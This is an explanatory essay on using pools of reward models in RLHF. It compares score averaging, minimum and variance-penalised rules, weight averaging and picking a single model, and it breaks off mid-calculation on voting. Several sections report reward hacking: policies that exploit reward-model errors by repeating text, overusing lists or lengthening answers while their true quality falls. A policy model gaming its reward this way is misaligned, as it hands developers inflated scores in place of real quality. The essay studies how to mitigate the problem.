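# Averaging several reward models or picking the best one: when score averaging loses

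## What is a reward model, and what are the choices when you have several?

A reward model is a neural network that gives an answer to a prompt a numerical score, which is higher when people are more likely to prefer the answer or when it is more likely to be correct. Developers use these scores to train language models, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the preferences come from people. They also use the scores to pick the best of several answers that a language model has written. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy.

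Many reward models are now available. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) evaluated more than 80 for a public leaderboard, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated over 100. A developer with a pool of reward models (the set available for one job) must decide how to use their scores for the same answer. The obvious choice is score averaging, which takes the unweighted mean in the reasonable hope that different models make different mistakes and that these partly cancel. The alternative is to rely on one model. Which works better depends a good deal on how much the models differ in quality and on whether the task resembles their training data.

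### From preference pairs to scores

Training starts from pairs. A labeller sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. The developer takes a copy of a language model, swaps the last layer, which predicts the next word, for a layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts the network until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The usual link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

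P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between two scores means a 50% chance that people prefer A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs. A pair adds almost nothing to this loss if the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and a lot if it scores well below.

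The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score for a given prompt changes neither the predictions nor the loss. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading it as the probability that an answer is correct. This hardly matters with a single reward model, because two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows.

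When you combine several models, adding a constant to one model's scores can change which answer wins. Suppose model 1 scores answers A and B at 2 and 1, while model 2 scores them at 0 and 3. The averages are 1 and 2 and the minimums are 0 and 1, so B wins either way. Now add 10 to both of model 2's scores, which changes nothing under the Bradley-Terry formula. The averages become 6 and 7, so B still wins, but the minimums become 2 and 1, so A wins. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that this makes the minimum and the median meaningless across models whose zero points differ. They added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

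Shifting one model's zero point does not change which answer has the highest average, but stretching its scale can. If model 1's original scores are multiplied by 10, to 20 and 10, the averages become 10 and 6.5, and A wins because model 1 now outweighs model 2. In principle the formula fixes the scale, since a gap of 1 has to mean a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, but in practice models depart from it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had to rescale their reward models' scores before comparing them, because their training labels always favoured the better answer, however slight the difference. Public reward models also differ in their loss functions. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, found that some output unbounded numbers and others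 output values between 0 and 1. Scores from different models are therefore normalised, or mapped to a common scale, before they are combined. One of the paper's methods sets a model's 5th percentile to 0 and its 95th to 1.

### Selecting answers and training the policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n answers from the policy, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the policy.

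In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model being trained) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of high-scoring answers. The objective subtracts a penalty for distance from the original policy, which discourages the policy from producing text where the scores are unreliable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of chosen and rejected answers and directly raises the policy's probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference copy of the policy. In its original form, DPO needs no separate reward model because people label the pairs, but a reward model can label them instead. In *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024), the policy writes several answers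 to each prompt, a reward model's scores determine which answer in a pair counts as chosen, and DPO updates the policy. The cycle then repeats with fresh answers.

Best-of-n and DPO on such pairs use only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between them, so the scale of a single model's scores can affect training even though it doesn't change which response best-of-n picks.

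All of these uses push towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. Overoptimisation, or reward hacking, is what happens when the score keeps going up past the point where true quality has stopped rising. Gao and colleagues measured it with a stand-in for human judgement: a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled the data for smaller reward models, and they then optimised against the smaller ones while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n they fitted the curve

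R(d) = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the distance between the original policy and the optimised one (as Kullback-Leibler divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality on this curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain is gone. They had fitted the form on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they went on to 60,000.

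### Out of distribution

A reward model is out of distribution when it has to score prompts or answers unlike those in its training data. For example, a model trained on people's preferences between chatbot replies may have learned to favour clear, polite and well-organised answers. That is little help in choosing between two answers to a graduate physics question when both have those qualities but one contains a sign error.

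*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested nine reward models on pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect. On MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, the models scored the correct answer higher in 63% to 79% of pairs. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the range was 53% to 59%, where random guessing would get 50%. Unfamiliarity may explain part of this drop, but GPQA questions are also hard.

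A newer result separates the two explanations better. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had scientists rate research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and then tested whether reward models could predict which of two ideas a scientist would rate higher. The best of the top three models available on RewardBench managed 53% for feasibility, 55% for probability of being true and 49% for novelty. Reward models that the team trained on such ratings reached between 62% and 69% in biology. The ratings were predictable, then, and the leaderboard models lacked the right training. (The team's models were also larger, at 14 billion parameters against 8 billion, which may explain some of the gap.)

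Both unfamiliar prompts and optimisation can take a reward model out of distribution. As a policy trains, it gradually writes answers unlike any in the reward model's data, even when the prompts stay the same.

### The choices

The table shows what a developer can do with a pool of k reward models. A "call" means running one reward model on one answer.

| Choice | Rule | Calls per answer | Information needed |
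|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Unweighted mean of the scores | k | A common scale |
| Vote | Each model backs its top answer, or passes or fails each answer; the most votes win | k | Nothing beyond the scores for top-answer votes; a pass mark per model otherwise |
| Take the minimum | Lowest of the k scores | k | A common scale and a common zero point |
| Penalise disagreement | Mean minus λ times the variance across models | k | A common scale and zero point, and a value for λ |
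| Weight | Mean with larger weights for more accurate models | k, or fewer if some weights are zero | A common scale, and an estimate of each model's accuracy on the task |
| Pick one model for everything | That model's score | 1 | Benchmark scores, or labelled answers from the task |
| Pick one model per prompt (routing) | Score of the model chosen for that prompt | 1, plus the cost of choosing | A rule that matches prompts to models, usually learned from labels or from feedback during training |

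The minimum and the disagreement penalty are cautious alternatives to the average. As Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, if one model wildly overrates a bad answer, the mean rises, but the minimum stays low as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it. The disagreement penalty uses the variance of the scores to lower the score of any answer on which the models disagree.

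The methods differ in how much computation they need more than the table might suggest. Saad-Falcon and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question and scored each with 33 models, which takes 3,300 calls per question instead of the 100 needed for one model. The methods also need different information. Weights normally come from labelled answers, although the same team estimated them largely from agreement among the models' verdicts, with labels for only five to ten questions. Nguyen and colleagues route without labels, using the policy's training loss as feedback on which reward model to try next. In practice, they choose one model per batch of prompts.

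The best single reward model can mean either the leaderboard best or the hindsight best. The leaderboard best is the model in the pool with the highest benchmark score, so a developer can choose it before seeing the task. The hindsight best is the model that turns out to do best on the task itself, and nobody can choose it in advance without labelled data. An average that loses to the hindsight best may therefore not have lost to any option available at the time.

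### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

The best-known leaderboards come from the Allen Institute for AI. RewardBench consists of 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, in four sections:

- Chat, with ordinary open-ended requests
- Chat Hard, with trick questions and rejected answers that look good but miss the instruction
- Safety, which tests for refusing dangerous requests and for not refusing harmless ones that contain alarming words
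- Reasoning, which sets working code against buggy code and right mathematics against wrong

A reward model scores the two answers separately and is counted as correct if the chosen answer scores higher, so random scoring gives 50% accuracy. The final score averages the section accuracies, with older preference test sets added as a fifth section at half weight.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. It covers factuality, precise instruction following (such as "Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, focus (whether the answer stays on the question) and ties. Outside the ties section, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Questions in the ties section, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have many right answers.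 A model does well on them if every right answer outscores every wrong one by more than the right answers differ among themselves. This is the only section where the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as the order of the scores.

A reward model's benchmark score depends heavily on how correct answers are counted. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models handle different style preferences, the best of 24 models picked the preferred answer 69.97% of the time from a pair and 49.27% of the time from a larger set. Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because of the different counting method and partly because the prompts are harder.

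A model's overall leaderboard score also averages very uneven abilities. The top model in the RewardBench 2 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 overall, but 98.4 on focus and 66.3 on precise instruction following. A model from Databricks was four points behind it overall but nearly eight points ahead in the ties category. A high score also may not carry over to a particular job.

### Trained together, or taken from a leaderboard

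Researchers use the word "ensemble" for two different things, and I think this explains much of the apparent conflict in the results.

One option is to train a set of near-identical reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the seed of the underlying language model, with five pretraining runs and five reward models from each. The resulting 25 models performed similarly on data like their training data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when used to pick the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time.

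Another option is a pool of unrelated reward models downloaded from a leaderboard, with different makers, base models, training data and loss functions. For general instruction following, Nguyen and colleagues used four models from RewardBench with about 7 billion parameters each. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 scoring models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including language models prompted to act as judges. These 33 models' success rates at picking a correct answer differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, and some models did no better than chance on GPQA.

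When reward models are trained together as an ensemble, no member is much better than the rest, so weighting them equally does little harm. In a pool drawn from a leaderboard, equal weights make a model that performs at chance count as much as the best one. The meaning of "better than a single model" also depends on the pool. Coste and colleagues compared their ensembles with the average result of the five members used singly, which is a fair baseline when the five are nearly alike but a very lenient one when they are not.

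## When does averaging reward models help?

The best evidence for ensembles comes from cases where one team trained the reward models together and used them on the task they were trained for. These ensembles usually outperform their typical member, and the gap tends to grow as best-of-n or reinforcement learning optimizes the score harder.

### Why a single reward model is easier to overoptimise

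Picking the highest-scoring answer also selects for the reward model's mistakes. If a model wildly overrates one answer in a thousand, a best-of-4 sample will rarely include such an answer, but a best-of-12,500 sample will include about twelve on average, and the search will return one of them instead of a good answer.

Suppose you have five such models whose mistakes are independent. Almost every answer that one model overrates gets sensible scores from the other four, so the error raises the average by only a fifth as much. An answer that all five overrate turns up about once in 10^15 samples. But real models trained on the same data share many mistakes, which averaging does not remove. How much an ensemble helps therefore depends on how much of each model's error the others don't share.

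Coste and colleagues were the first to try ensembles against overoptimisation in RLHF for language models. They copied the simulated set-up of Gao and colleagues. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled 46,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained much smaller "proxy" reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on those labels. Human labellers often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so in one version the team made 25% of the labels wrong. They optimised against five proxies that differed only in their random seed, using best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers and PPO for 3,000 steps.

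In best-of-n, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary, but the win rates are easier to read. With noisy labels, the answer with the highest average score beat a single model's choice on 57.8% of prompts when the proxies had 44 million parameters, and on 72.3% when they had 1.3 billion.

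Held-out loss, the usual test of a reward model, would not have helped anyone choose a safe single model here. The proxy with the worst held-out loss was not overoptimised, while others with better losses were. When five models look alike on the available data but behave differently under optimisation, averaging them at least avoids the risk of picking the wrong one.

Overoptimisation is easy to see in some of the answers. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained by PPO against a single reward model named the right one and then kept repeating that it was a major hub. Coste and colleagues think the policy had learned to write long answers regardless of content. The policies trained on the ensembles avoided the repetition but still got facts wrong. One put the airport 43 miles away and another 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Reward models with 44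 million parameters can hardly check such a fact, even when five are combined.

### Mean, minimum or a penalty for disagreement

Coste and colleagues compared the mean with the two cautious rules. They call the minimum "worst-case optimisation" and the disagreement penalty (the mean minus λ times the variance) "uncertainty-weighted optimisation".

Suppose five reward models all score a good answer at 2.5. Four of them score a bad answer at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, but the fifth scores it at 7.0 because it doesn't detect the answer's flaw.

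| Rule | Bad answer | Good answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.5 | Bad |
| Worst case | 1.9 | 2.5 | Good |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | Good |

When the labels were noisy, the mean still overoptimised in best-of-n, while the two cautious rules did not. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but removed it only when combined with a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, for distance from the original policy. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to achieve the same, which restricted the policy so much that its final gold score fell.

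The spread of the reward models' scores during PPO suggests why. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the uncertainty-weighted score. The policy trained on the mean was drifting towards answers that some models overrated and others did not.

The three rules turn out to be closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who can shift weight towards the more pessimistic members but pays a price for departing from equal weights. The price depends on a number β. If the k members' scores are R₁, …, R_k, the resulting score is

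−β log((1/k) Σ exp(−Rᵢ/β))

When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, so the formula gives roughly the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = 1/(2β).

The formula also shows a weakness of the variance penalty. For the bad answer in the table, λ = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1, and the full formula gives 2.2. The variance penalty gives 1.0, which is lower than any of the five models' scores. A single outlier can lower the result this much because a score far above the rest increases the penalty just as one far below does.

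Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β to the coefficient that already penalises distance from the original policy, so that λ needs no tuning. But a coefficient of 0.01 implies λ = 50, far above the values, such as 0.1 and 0.5, that gave Coste and colleagues good results. Hahami and colleagues, who ran no experiments, suspect that a tuned λ makes up for variances that do not track the models' real uncertainty. Small ensembles make this worse, since a variance estimated from five members is typically off by about 71%.

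*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the cautious minimum rule to DPO by applying it to the reward functions implied by several trained policies. But experiments since Coste and colleagues' have been more favorable to the plain mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the rules, with the mean usually best or close to it. With their largest reward models and best-of-64 summaries, the mean won 90.0% of comparisons against the starting policy and the minimum won 88.3%. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller models on the same task.

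Fu and Xue (2026) reran this comparison in *UMM-RM* and got similar results. They trained four reward models from different seeds on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, and combined their scores with each of the three rules in PPO. They then compared the resulting policies with one trained on a reward model of their own design. The policy trained on the mean came closest to matching it, winning 17.6% of comparisons and losing 22.0% (the rest were ties). Uncertainty weighting won 13.7% and lost 23.9%, and the minimum won 11.5% and lost 28.3%.

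Label noise may explain much of the difference. Coste and colleagues saw the mean overoptimise in best-of-n only after corrupting a quarter of the labels. Each training run can fit such random errors in its own way, so the members disagree and a cautious rule can use that disagreement. Both later studies used real human preferences, which contain less random mistakes. People may favour longer answers, for example, and all members can learn the same bias.

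### Where the differences between members come from

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes, and changing the fine-tuning seed is an easy but limited way to get them. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much more it helps to vary the pretraining seed as well. They used pretrained copies of T5, a Google language model, in three sizes. A "fine-tuning ensemble" consists of five reward models trained from one pretrained copy, while a "pretraining ensemble" takes one reward model from each copy.

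The team measured how much reward models disagree about answers that one of them has selected, using TL;DR, a task in which the policy summarises Reddit posts. One 3-billion-parameter reward model selected the best of 64 summaries, and the others scored that summary. It beat a random summary by 2.21 points on the first model's scores, by 1.96 on the scores of models built from the same pretrained copy, and by 1.68 on the scores of models built from copies with a different pretraining seed. The gain was therefore about a quarter smaller when the pretraining seed differed, but only about a tenth smaller when the models came from the same copy, which suggests that those models had inherited some of the same mistakes.

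This may also explain an older failure. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who trained ensembles of reward models and used the disagreement among them to decide which comparisons people should label next. This method worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving guessed that the reward models were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model.

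Greater diversity improved best-of-n results. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected answer above one from the starting policy. Reward models with 3 billion parameters selected the answers, and each ensemble used the mean of its members' scores.

| Task | Average single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
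| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data. Single models were again significantly worse on both tasks. Pretraining ensembles again beat fine-tuning ensembles on summaries, but the difference was not significant for assistant replies.

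In reinforcement learning, how much an ensemble helped depended on how far the policy could move from its starting point. A lower penalty lets it move further. The next table gives the judge's average score for summaries after training, again with 3-billion-parameter reward models and ensembles that take the mean score.

| Penalty coefficient | Average single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
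|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.74 | −0.71 | −0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the heaviest penalty, the policy barely changes and all three options are equivalent. With the lightest, both ensembles lead by more than 0.6 points. The pattern was similar for assistant replies, where all three options reached 0.76 at the heaviest penalty and 2.25, 2.56 and 2.65 at the lightest. So an ensemble helps most when a developer intends to optimise hard.

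Varying the pretraining seed adds no visible benefit in the table, but it mattered a great deal with 770-million-parameter reward models. At the lightest penalty, the scores at that size were 1.43 for a single model, 1.56 for the fine-tuning ensemble and 2.04 for the pretraining ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues also compared policies at equal distances from the starting point, which is fairer than comparing them at equal penalties, and on that basis preferred pretraining ensembles overall.

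None of this eliminated overoptimisation. When the team used the smallest reward models, with 220 million parameters, and cut the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01, the judge's score for summaries fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single model and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the pretraining ensemble. The ensemble's drop was much smaller, but the policy still got worse while its reward rose.

Averaging did not remove errors that several members shared. In the preference data for the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were in list format, so the labels did not favour lists. Yet after reinforcement learning against the pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists. The same happened with three of the five members when each was used alone. Several reward models had separately come to overrate lists, and the average kept the error. Summaries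 also doubled in length under the ensemble. The labels did slightly favour longer summaries, but training greatly exaggerated that preference. Shared errors are especially hard for the cautious rules to handle, because there is no sign of a mistake when the members agree on it.

### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

Score averaging is slow. Fu and Xue's ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long as a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *WARM*. They fine-tune several reward models, then average each weight (an adjustable number in the network) across them to produce a single network that takes no longer to run than any one of the originals.

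Two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same function with their internal units in a different order. Unit 12 in one may compute what unit 340 computes in the other, so averaging the networks weight by weight would blend unrelated units. Starting from the same pretrained model largely prevents this mismatch, because fine-tuning changes the network too little to rearrange its units.

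Two reward models have linear mode connectivity if mixing their weights in a given proportion produces a model at least as accurate as the same mixture of their two accuracies. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this property on 92,000 pairs of summaries from language models that had not written any of the training data, though the gains in accuracy were under one percentage point. The reward models they tested differed in the order of their training data, in settings such as the learning rate, or in the checkpoint from which fine-tuning began.

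Weight averaging requires models that start from the same pretrained weights, so it can't combine the members of a pretraining ensemble, even though they are more diverse than members that share a pretrained model. It also can't combine models with different architectures, which rules out most pools of models drawn from a leaderboard.

Ramé and colleagues trained one policy against the average of six reward models and another against the best single one. The policy trained against the average won 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the same large language model that had supplied the preference labels. The team picked the best single model by its accuracy on the 92,000 out-of-distribution pairs, which makes it a more demanding baseline than the average member that Coste, Eisenstein and their colleagues used. Accuracy on those pairs did not fully predict performance, though. In one best-of-n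 experiment, the model ranked second on them did better than the one ranked first.

The 79.4% does not come from a comparison with score averaging, which Ramé and colleagues tested with only two models to limit compute. Weight averaging with two models did better, and with six it did better still. Using ten delayed overoptimisation further but did not raise the peak, and they suspect this is because the four extra models were less accurate than the first six.

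Ramé and colleagues also suggest why averaging weights might beat averaging scores when labels are noisy. In a simplified two-layer network, a feature that a training run learns with probability p counts in proportion to p in the score average, but in proportion to p² in the weight average. A feature that every run learns keeps its full influence under both methods, while one that only one run in five learns, such as a quirk that helps the model memorise wrong labels, has an influence of 0.2 in the score average and 0.04 in the weight average. When they corrupted 25% of the labels, the weight average did memorise fewer of the corrupted labels. By the same argument, though, a bias found in every member survives in full, and they expect that if all members reward length, their weight average will too.

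Fu and Xue's own reward model, UMM-RM, first released in December 2025, creates the diversity inside one network. They make eight copies of its feed-forward layers (one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model), keep one copy active for all text and let the network select among the other seven during training. They then merge all eight into a network of the original size. The version that used six of the seven copies at a time narrowly beat the mean of four reward models, as described above, but the version that used four lost to that mean, by 17.1% to 11.8%. An ordinary reward model in the same study picked the more helpful of two replies only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so UMM-RM's large gains over that baseline don't mean much. The best version's 2.6-point lead over the ensemble, which reached 55.0%, is more informative.

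### How equal the members need to be

In the successful ensembles, every member was trained on the task it was later used for, and no member was much better than the others. When Ramé and colleagues then added weaker models, the peak stopped rising.

In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) averaged reward models that were less alike. They trained two models to score answers to questions about images as well as text, using the same seven datasets but different base models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Across three multimodal benchmarks, the plain average of the two models' scores reached an accuracy of 82.6, while neither model alone exceeded 81.0.

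Broken down by benchmark, and with two text-only benchmarks added, the results are more mixed:

| Benchmark | Qwen | InternVL | Gap between them | Average of scores | Gain over the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 79.9 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 83.4 | +3.5 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 90.6 | 87.8 | 2.8 | 92.9 | +2.3 |
| RewardBench (text) | 80.9 | 86.0 | 5.1 | 85.8 | −0.2 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 72.6 | 66.7 | 5.9 | 71.5 | −1.1 |
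| RM-Bench (text) | 68.7 | 76.2 | 7.5 | 75.7 | −0.5 |

Averaging helped on the two benchmarks where the models were within three points of each other, and slightly hurt on the three where they were at least five points apart. Five results from one pair of models can't establish a threshold, and the overlap between the models' errors must matter too. But the average never fell far below the better model and was always well above the worse one, so averaging would have been a good choice for a developer who didn't know which model was better for a given job.

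Weighting the models by accuracy did worse than weighting them equally, scoring 81.2 against 82.6 on the multimodal benchmarks and 77.6 against 80.7 on text. The text result is odd, since giving more weight to the better text model should have helped. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 examples from the training datasets, which may have been a poor guide to performance on the benchmarks.

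Adding a third reward model, based on the text-only language model Qwen3-8B, did raise the average on the text benchmarks, from 80.7 to 82.7, above the 81.1 of the better original model. Zhang and colleagues attributed the gain to diversity. But they had also found that text-only language models judge text better than multimodal ones, so the third model's accuracy may have mattered as much as its difference from the other two.

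## How can out-of-distribution models make the average worse than the best model?

The ensembles that worked had members of similar quality, all trained for the task. If only one model in a pool suits the task and the others are out of distribution, the others may add random noise, respond only weakly to quality, or score the same wrong answers too highly. Random noise does little harm because most of it cancels in the average. A shared bias does much more harm, which grows with each additional model that has the same bias.

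The thresholds below show how bad the other models must be before averaging does worse than the best one. They don't measure how bad real reward models are. They are derived here from standard formulas for averages and votes, and checked against published results on forecasting and juries where these exist. "The good model" means the one that suits the task, so it is also the best model in hindsight.

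### Random noise

Suppose each model's score equals the answer's true quality plus a random error that is zero on average. The good model's errors have variance s², those of the other J − 1 models have variance t², and all the errors are independent. The variance of the mean's error is then the sum of the variances divided by J²:

(s² + (J − 1)t²) / J²

The mean beats the good model when this is smaller than s². Multiplying both sides by J² and subtracting s² gives (J − 1)t² < (J² − 1)s². Since J² − 1 = (J − 1)(J + 1), this simplifies to

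t² < (J + 1)s²

With two models, averaging helps as long as the worse model's error variance is less than three times the better model's. With ten models, the limit is eleven times.

*About the theory of simple average forecast combinations* (Käso, 2020) gives a more general condition for economic forecasts. When errors are uncorrelated, one forecast beats the simple average only if its error variance is below the average variance divided by the number of forecasts. Putting s² and t² into that condition gives the same limit. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) considers two people estimating a number. Averaging their estimates multiplies the better person's error variance by (1 + m)/4, where m is the worse person's variance divided by the better person's, so the average is worse than the better person's estimate when m is above 3.

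Accuracy on pairs of answers is easier to picture than variance. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the two answers differ in quality by a fixed amount, a model's chance of ranking them correctly depends only on that amount divided by the standard deviation of its errors. If the good model is right on 80% of such pairs, a model with three times its error variance is right on 68.6%, and one with eleven times is right on 60.0%. Averaging the good model with nine models that are each right only 61% of the time would therefore still improve on the good model alone, provided the errors are independent, so independent noise alone is a weak explanation for an average that loses.

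Correlation changes this quickly. Käso writes the error variance of the mean as

V/J + (1 − 1/J)C

where V is the average variance of the models' errors and C is the average covariance between them. With ten models, only a tenth of V remains, but nine tenths of C does. Suppose the errors of the weaker models have correlation ρ with one another and none with the good model's errors. The extra covariance adds (J − 1)(J − 2)ρt² to the top of the first fraction above, and the same algebra gives

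t² < (J + 1)s² / (1 + (J − 2)ρ)

For ten models and ρ = 0.5, the limit is a factor of 2.2. The table also includes a pair of models whose errors correlate with each other.

| Pool | Largest t²/s² at which the mean still wins | Accuracy each weaker model needs if the good one has 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, independent errors | 3 | 68.6% |
| Two models, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.7 | 74.1% |
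| Ten models, independent errors | 11 | 60.0% |
| Ten models, the nine weaker ones correlated at 0.5 | 2.2 | 71.5% |

At ρ = 1/3, the limit is 3 for a pool of any size. If ρ is lower, the limit rises as the pool grows, so a larger pool can include weaker models before the average becomes worse than the best model. If ρ is higher, the limit falls towards 1/ρ as the pool grows.

The average can also be worse than the best model when the other models share its errors and add their own. *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?* (Chan and Pauwels, 2015) considers a case where every other forecast contains the best forecast's error plus some extra error unrelated to it. No weighted average of these forecasts can beat the best one, because averaging shrinks only the extra error. Something similar could happen if every reward model in a pool overrates long answers and the out-of-distribution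 ones also have other faults.

Models in a real pool usually differ in quality by degrees, and Käso has a rule for that case too. Let J be the number of models and q the smallest error variance in the pool divided by the largest. If correlations are positive, as they nearly always are for forecasts, the mean is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best model when the average correlation is at most (Jq − 1)/(J − 1). For ten models, this limit is 0.44 if the variances differ by at most a factor of two, and 0.17 if they differ by at most a factor of four. Above the limit, the mean may still do better than the best model, but it isn't guaranteed to.

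Forecasters' errors are usually much more correlated than that, yet averaging has an excellent record in economics. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) examined predictions of US economic growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Among 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors, and few had correlations below 0.4. But the forecasters were also about equally accurate, which Elliott attributes to poor ones leaving the survey or being dropped. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that equal weights are optimal when all error variances are equal and so are all covariances. Reward models trained together come close to meeting this condition. Models taken from a leaderboard may not, since one that is poor at graduate physics can still rank well because of good scores on chat and safety.

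All these limits compare the mean with the model that turns out to be best, which a developer may not be able to identify in advance. Suppose the model that is right on 80% of pairs is averaged with an independent one that has six times its error variance and is right on 63.4%. The mean is right on 73.8%, which is worse than the good model. But a developer choosing between the two models beats the mean only by picking the good one more than 62% of the time. Bednarik and Schultze describe a similar conclusion by Soll and Larrick (2009) about human advice, that averaging usually beats choosing unless one person is much better and it is easy to see which. Choosing also does better relative to averaging when both people share a bias.

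### Scores that barely respond to quality

Out of distribution, a model may also respond only weakly to what makes an answer good. For example, a model trained on chat may miss a sign error. Suppose each weaker model's score contains only a fraction a of the true quality, and every model's score has independent noise with the same variance s².

The mean then contains (1 + (J − 1)a)/J of the true quality, and its noise has standard deviation s/√J. What matters for ranking answers is the first divided by the second, which is (1 + (J − 1)a)/(s√J). For the good model alone it is 1/s. The mean therefore wins if 1 + (J − 1)a > √J, or

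a > (√J − 1)/(J − 1) = 1/(√J + 1)

That is 0.41 for two models and 0.24 for ten. If the good model is right on 80% of pairs, the others need to be right on 63.6% when there are two models in total and 58.0% when there are ten.

These figures are a little lower than the ones for extra noise because a model that responds weakly to quality has less influence on the mean. Its scores are equivalent to those of a model with full signal and large noise, divided by a constant. The division reduces the noise to an ordinary level, but it also shrinks the signal and the model's effect on the average.

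As before, the result depends mostly on the models' noise being independent. If the noise of the nine weaker models correlates at 0.5, the fraction they need rises from 0.24 to 0.64, and the accuracy they need rises from 58.0% to 70.6%.

A model at chance has a = 0, so it adds only noise to the average. Adding one such model lowers the accuracy of the mean from 80% to 72.4%, and adding nine lowers it to 60.5%, even when the noise is independent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that ready-made scoring models vary widely in accuracy, especially on out-of-distribution tasks, so a pool could well include some that are close to chance.

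### Votes

Voting avoids the problem of scale, but it has the same weakness when abilities are unequal. Suppose three models vote on which of two answers is correct. One is right 90% of the time, the other two are right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right in two cases:

- The best model is right and at least one of the others agrees: 0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.756
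- The best model is wrong and both of the others are right: 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036

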